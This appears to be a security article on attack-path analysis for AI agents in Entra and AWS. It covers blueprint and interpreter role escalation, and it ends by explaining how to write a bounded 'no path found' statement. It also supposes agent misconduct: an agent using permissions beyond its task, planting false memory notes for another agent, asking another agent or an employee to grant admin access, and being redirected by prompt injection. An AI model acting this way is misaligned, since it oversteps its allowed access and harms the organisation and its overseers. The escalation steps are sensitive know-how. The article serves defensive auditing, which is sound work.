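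For ReportBuilder, the cautious search left eight permissions to investigate. The role's owner could remove the ones it doesn't need, such as replacing Lambda code, sending commands, reading their output, and creating or changing schedules. The owner could also limit the role to one folder of sales data and one parameter, after checking that neither contains a password. Only the permission to start a schedule in Almanac would then need further study, though the owner would have to keep passwords out of the folder and parameter from then on.

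Many applications probably have permissions they don't need. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions of 789 real applications built on services like Lambda with the permissions they needed. It found that 47.7% had excess permissions, and 18.8% had unnecessary permissions that could allow escalation. Removing such permissions makes a cautious search more practical because it leaves fewer permissions to investigate.

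The cautious approach is less practical for protecting a particular target. To show that nobody can reach a payroll database, a company would have to run the cautious search from every principal an attacker might control. Any of these principals with an unstudied write permission in the database's account would appear as a possible threat, so the company would again have a long list of paths that may not exist.

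## What does a report of no paths establish about an AI agent?

AI agents are good candidates for this kind of close scrutiny. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and uses tools that let it, for example, read files, run code or call other services. Much of what it reads may come from outsiders. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page in the hope that the agent will follow them. An agent can also do harm without an attacker, by misunderstanding its task.

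A path search from an agent's identity is meant to show how far damage could spread. It assumes that the agent, or someone controlling it, will use every permission the agent has, and looks for chains of steps to other accounts. The graph can't show how likely the agent is to behave that way.

### Which accounts does an agent use?

Many agents use the same kinds of account as other software. An agent on a company's own network might run under a service account, and an agent on AWS usually runs under a role. Microsoft has also introduced accounts specifically for agents, called Entra Agent ID. Compass Security, a security company that tested the system in 2026, describes four kinds of object:

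| Object | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Blueprint | A template for a group of agents, which also holds the credentials they sign in with |
| Blueprint principal | Represents the blueprint in one tenant and manages its agents there |
| Agent identity | The main account an agent uses, with its own permissions |
| Agent user | An optional second account that behaves much like an employee's |

One agent may use several accounts. Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents, lets them run code in isolated environments called code interpreters. According to Unit 42, these have their own roles, separate from the agent's. In Entra, an agent might have both an agent identity and an agent user, and some agents act with the permissions of whoever is using them. A search from only one of these accounts can miss paths that start from the others.

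### One blueprint, many agents

An Entra agent can sign in only through its blueprint, which uses a credential to get a token for that agent. The agent then exchanges this token for one that other services accept. Anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can therefore sign in as any agent made from it. To represent this path, a tool needs an edge from the blueprint to each of its agent identities.

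These agents may be in other companies' tenants. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) demonstrates this with a blueprint that had no agents in its home tenant. A subsidiary had used the blueprint to create an agent that could issue temporary sign-in codes to employees. Anyone who controlled the blueprint could sign in as that agent and take over an account with full control of the subsidiary's tenant. A graph of the home tenant alone would have shown no paths from the blueprint.

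An agent can also have permissions that don't appear on its own account. A company can grant a permission once, on the blueprint principal, and let all the agents inherit it, as long as the blueprint marks the permission as inheritable. For an agent identity a with blueprint B and blueprint principal P, the permissions to use other services' APIs are

Permissions(a) = Direct(a) ∪ (Inheritable(B) ∩ Granted(P))

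Compass Security found that looking up an agent identity doesn't show the permissions it inherits. A collector that read only agent identities would miss every path that depends on those permissions.

The search is still necessary even though Microsoft prevents agents from holding some powerful permissions. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 API permissions to an agent identity, and Microsoft blocked 97 of them. The 944 it allowed included six that Compass Security considers dangerous. For example, Microsoft blocks Application.ReadWrite.All but allows Application.ReadUpdate.All, which also lets an agent add credentials to applications.

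A tool's existing rules may not work for agents either. Agent identities are a kind of service principal, so a developer might reuse the rule that an Application Administrator can take over any service principal. But in Compass Security's tests, Application Administrators couldn't control agents or their blueprints. Two other roles, AI Administrator and Agent ID Administrator, could make every blueprint change the company tested. A tool that reused the old rule would report false paths from Application Administrators and miss real ones from the other two roles.

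### Agents that act as their makers

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents. An agent's builder can let it connect to other services with the builder's own credentials. Suppose Viktor builds an agent that manages servers in Azure, connects it with his credentials and shares it with the help desk. When Maria from the help desk asks the agent to do something, Azure checks Viktor's permissions, not hers. If Viktor also lets people use the agent without signing in, anyone with the link can make the same request.

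Kohler says agents rarely act as the user who invoked them. In a path search, permission to use an agent can therefore matter as much as permission to change an account. Permission to edit the agent matters more, because an editor can change its instructions and tools while the agent keeps using its maker's credentials.

Using Viktor's agent doesn't necessarily give Maria control of his account, though. If the agent's only tool restarts servers, for example, a search that continued from the agent to everything Viktor can reach would produce false positives.

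### What BloodHound's preview covers

*Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes an extension that adds many of these links to the commercial edition of BloodHound. SpecterOps announced the extension as a preview on July 28, 2026. One of its edge types, AZAgent_ActsAs, records that an agent uses someone else's identity. The extension also covers Power Automate, which runs automated workflows, and part of Azure AI Foundry, a platform for building AI applications.

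| Area | Covered | Not covered at the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entra Agent ID | Blueprints, agent identities, their owners and administrators, and the matching service principals | None named |
| Copilot Studio | Agents, their owners, who may use them, and whether they use the maker's credentials | None named |
| Power Automate and connections | Flows, the flows they start, and the connections they use | Who shares a connection, which identity it gives access to, and who has permission only to run a flow |
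| Azure AI Foundry | Projects and roles assigned at account level | Agents and their identities, links between agents, and roles and connections within a project |

Shamir explains that the extension omits these relationships until SpecterOps can collect and validate them reliably. The extension draws AZAgent_ActsAs only after confirming that the agent doesn't act on behalf of its user. AWSHound, by contrast, includes a relationship when the permission has an unknown condition.

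The omissions reduce false positives but can hide real paths. If Maria has permission to run a flow but no other access to it, and the flow uses Viktor's connection, the extension draws no edge for her permission. A search from Maria may find nothing, even though she can start a flow that acts with Viktor's access.

### A role with more power than Microsoft intended

Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for people who manage agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, the role covers only agent-related objects. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that someone with this role could also make themselves the owner of unrelated service principals. An owner can take over a service principal by adding a credential to it. In Silverfort's demonstration, a user with only this role took over a service principal that had full control of the tenant.

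Silverfort thinks this happened because agent identities are built on ordinary service principals. If Microsoft checked for permission to change an agent's owner without confirming that the object was an agent, the permission would also work on other service principals. Application objects, which define an application's settings, were not affected.

About 99% of the customer tenants Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal. More than half used agent identities, and almost half of those had over 100 agent identities. But few had assigned the Agent ID Administrator role, so the flaw probably opened a usable path in far fewer tenants.

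Silverfort found the flaw on February 24, 2026, and reported it to Microsoft on March 1. Microsoft confirmed on April 9 that it had fully deployed a fix, and Silverfort published its findings two weeks later. Holders of the role can no longer change the owners of service principals that don't belong to agents.

A rule based on Microsoft's documentation would have missed these paths before the fix, while one based on Silverfort's findings would now report paths that no longer exist. As with BadSuccessor, which paths existed changed even though the customer's permissions had not.

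After the fix, holders of the role can still control blueprints and therefore the agents made from them. Compass Security demonstrated that control of a blueprint is enough to gain full control of the tenant if one of its agents can assign Entra roles.

### The same permissions under two catalogs

Suppose a company has an agent on AWS that sorts customer support tickets. It runs under a role called TicketAgent. Customers sometimes attach spreadsheets, so a developer lets the agent create code interpreters, start sessions in them and run code. AWS's *Resource and session management* includes all three permissions in the policy it gives for using the interpreter.

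The developer also wants the interpreter to read files from S3, which requires giving it a role. A sample policy in AWS's toolkit documentation lets its holder pass any role whose name begins with "AmazonBedrockAgentCore", and the developer copies that permission into TicketAgent's policy. One matching role is AmazonBedrockAgentCorePlatform, or Platform for short. It belongs to another agent, which manages the AWS account and has administrator permissions.

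TicketAgent can now create an interpreter that runs under Platform and use it to act as an administrator. For a principal p and a role r, this requires

PassRole(p, r) ∧ Create(p) ∧ Start(p) ∧ Invoke(p) ∧ Trusts(r, AgentCore)

The first four terms are p's permissions to pass the role, create an interpreter, start a session and run code in it. The last means that the role trusts AgentCore. Software Secured, a penetration testing company, notes that agent roles and interpreter roles often trust the same service. A role intended for one agent may therefore work in an interpreter created by another.

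Software Secured tested an escalation through a code interpreter in two AWS accounts. The escalation worked in the unrestricted account, and an organization-wide policy blocked it in the other. Software Secured did the research with Sonrai Security, which sells the product that applied the policy, but AWS customers can write such policies themselves.

Pathfinding.cloud lists this technique as bedrock-001, and Datadog Security Labs noted in December 2025 that PMapper doesn't detect it. PMapper's last release came more than three years before the first preview of AgentCore. If TicketAgent has no other route to Platform, PMapper will report no path between them, even with complete and current data, but someone who checks the same permissions against pathfinding.cloud will find one.

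Newer tools may not find it either. In August 2026, SpecterOps put Bedrock first on its list of planned AWSHound collectors, and it plans to add the service to BloodHound's commercial edition. AWSHound has an edge for passing a role to a service, but the announcement's example involves Lambda, and the announcement doesn't list the other services the edge covers.

Adding this technique shouldn't require a Bedrock collector. TicketAgent creates the interpreter itself, so a tool needs only TicketAgent's permissions, the roles it can pass and which of those roles trust AgentCore. AWSHound already collects this information from IAM.

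To find a related attack path, which uses an existing interpreter, a tool needs a collector that lists interpreters and their roles. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* explains that anyone who can run code in a custom interpreter can effectively use the interpreter's role, even without permission to pass that role. Suppose another team has created an interpreter that runs under Platform, and TicketAgent has permission to use every interpreter in the account. Removing TicketAgent's permission to pass roles would block the first route but not this one.

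Running an interpreter in its restricted "Sandbox" mode only partly solves this. Sonrai found that many calls to AWS services failed in this mode, but several S3 operations still worked. AWS also doesn't log interpreter use by default, so the company might not notice if TicketAgent used the wrong one.

Coverage is improving in other products. BeyondTrust's commercial identity product added AgentCore runtimes (the environments that agents run in) to its graph in May 2026, according to its release notes, *Identity Security Insights 26.05*. Prowler also draws on pathfinding.cloud, but its user guide doesn't list which techniques its queries cover. A customer of either product should check for both interpreter techniques by name, or try the product on a vulnerable test environment such as those from Datadog Security Labs.

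### Routes outside the permission graph

Even if a tool covered every AWS technique, the ticket agent could gain access in ways that don't depend on its AWS permissions. A customer might paste a password into a support ticket, or an employee might attach a file that contains an access key. AWS collectors don't read tickets, so they would miss these credentials, but an agent that reads thousands of tickets has many chances to find one.

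The agent could also ask another agent for help. Suppose the Platform agent accepts requests from other agents. TicketAgent can't assume Platform's role, but it can ask the Platform agent to create a new administrator account. Whether this works depends on the Platform agent's instructions, its tools and how its model responds. A graph can show that one agent is allowed to contact another, but AWS's policies don't determine whether the second agent will carry out the request.

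In some AWS accounts, agents had much more direct access to one another. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes roles that an AWS setup tool created automatically for new agents. These let any agent invoke any other agent, run code under its interpreter's role, and read or change its memory (the information it saves between conversations). Unit 42 found that reading another agent's memory also required knowing its identifier. AWS now says these roles are for development and testing, but a company may still be using them in production.

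A complete tool could draw edges for the permissions to invoke an agent or use its interpreter. Changing an agent's memory is harder to model. For example, TicketAgent might save a false note that the Platform agent reads a week later and acts on. The permission to write the note is in AWS, but the note's effect depends on whether the Platform agent acts on it.

An agent's tools create similar problems. In another of Software Secured's tests, a user with few permissions could change a Lambda function but couldn't run it, because only Bedrock was allowed to. A Bedrock agent used the function as a tool, and the user could talk to that agent. When the user asked the agent to use the tool, the changed code ran with the function's permissions. A search would find this route if it treated permission to change a function as enough to gain the function's role, but could miss it if it also required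 permission to run the function.

People can provide a route too. If the ticket agent can send email, it could ask Viktor to approve a request or reset a password. A permission graph won't show whether Viktor would agree, but a company can limit whom the agent contacts and require a second person to approve such changes.

### What should a report of no paths say?

None of these tools can show that the ticket agent has no way to reach administrator access. A supportable statement has to describe the search precisely enough for someone else to repeat it and see what it left out.

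| What to state | Why it matters for the ticket agent |
| --- | --- |
| Starting identities | The agent and its code interpreter may have different roles |
| Targets | A search for paths to an administrator doesn't rule out a path to customer data |
| Tool, version, catalog and extensions | PMapper and pathfinding.cloud give different answers for the same permissions |
| Collectors run, their versions and any data they couldn't read | Without a list of interpreters, a tool can't show who could take over their roles |
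| Date of collection | Someone may have changed a policy since |
| Exclusions | The agent may find a password in a ticket or ask another agent for help |

An old version of a collector could cause a tool to miss a path even if the collector finishes without an error. In September 2026, SpecterOps warned that a planned change to how BloodHound Enterprise imports data could cause duplicate nodes or mismatched identities for customers using old versions of AzureHound or OpenHound, another of its collectors. If one agent appeared as two nodes, a path could reach the first while all the edges leading onward started from the second. SpecterOps said it would reject data from those versions starting with the November release.

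Searching from each of an agent's identities can still miss a path that combines their permissions. Suppose TicketAgent can create an interpreter and pass Platform to it, but only TicketTools, the role of the agent's existing interpreter, can start a session and run code. The agent can use both roles, so it can create the interpreter as TicketAgent and run code in it as TicketTools. But neither role has all four permissions, so a rule that requires them on one principal draws no edge, and separate searches from the two roles find nothing. Someone therefore needs to compare the agent's combined permissions with the catalog.

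An honest list of exclusions for the original TicketAgent role would have shown that PMapper doesn't check whether a role can gain another role's permissions through AgentCore. Anyone who then looked at TicketAgent's policy would have seen that it could create interpreters and pass roles to them. The company should have reported this as a known path, regardless of PMapper's result.

Suppose the company fixes the policy. TicketAgent can no longer create interpreters or pass roles, and it can use only one interpreter, which runs under TicketTools. That role can only read ticket attachments in one S3 folder. After checking both roles again, the company could write:

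> On December 1, 2026, the security team searched for paths from TicketAgent and TicketTools to any principal with administrator permissions in the Support AWS account. PMapper 1.1.5 found none, using IAM data collected that day with no read errors. The team also compared the two roles' combined permissions with the pathfinding.cloud catalog downloaded that day and found no technique they could use. A manual check confirmed that TicketAgent can use only the interpreter that runs under TicketTools. The search did not cover other AWS accounts, access to customer data, or techniques missing from both PMapper and pathfinding.cloud. PMapper did not fully evaluate policy conditions. The team did not check for credentials in tickets or attachments, or test what other agents or employees might do at the agent's request.

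This is longer than "no path found", but a reader can tell which risks remain. If the agent regularly talks to the Platform agent, for example, the last exclusion may matter more than everything PMapper checked. The company could then test how the Platform agent responds to dangerous requests, or stop the two agents from communicating.

### When does the statement lapse?

The statement remains true as a record of what the team did on December 1, but the company should stop relying on it as soon as something it depends on changes. A change to either role's permissions would require another search, as would giving the agent a new tool, interpreter or account.

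Changes to other principals can also add paths. A role's trust policy may name a whole AWS account, and SpecterOps notes that this can include principals created after the policy. The team should therefore repeat the search after any change in the account that could add a path, even if nobody has edited TicketAgent or TicketTools.

The statement also lapses if someone publishes a technique that uses the permissions these roles still have. If the team saved the data from December 1, it can use them to check whether a path using the new technique already existed then. To check whether the path exists now, the team needs new data.

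Prowler's hosted version scans AWS every 24 hours by default, which keeps the data current but doesn't add attack techniques to the catalog. A statement that no path was found should therefore give the dates of both the catalog and the scan.

Some changes come without warning. AWS might add a feature that makes an old permission more powerful, or an attacker might discover a technique and keep it secret. An expiry date makes the team look again for new features and newly published research, though it can't protect against a secret technique. Thirty days would be reasonable for the ticket agent, because its two roles have so few permissions that rechecking them should take little time.
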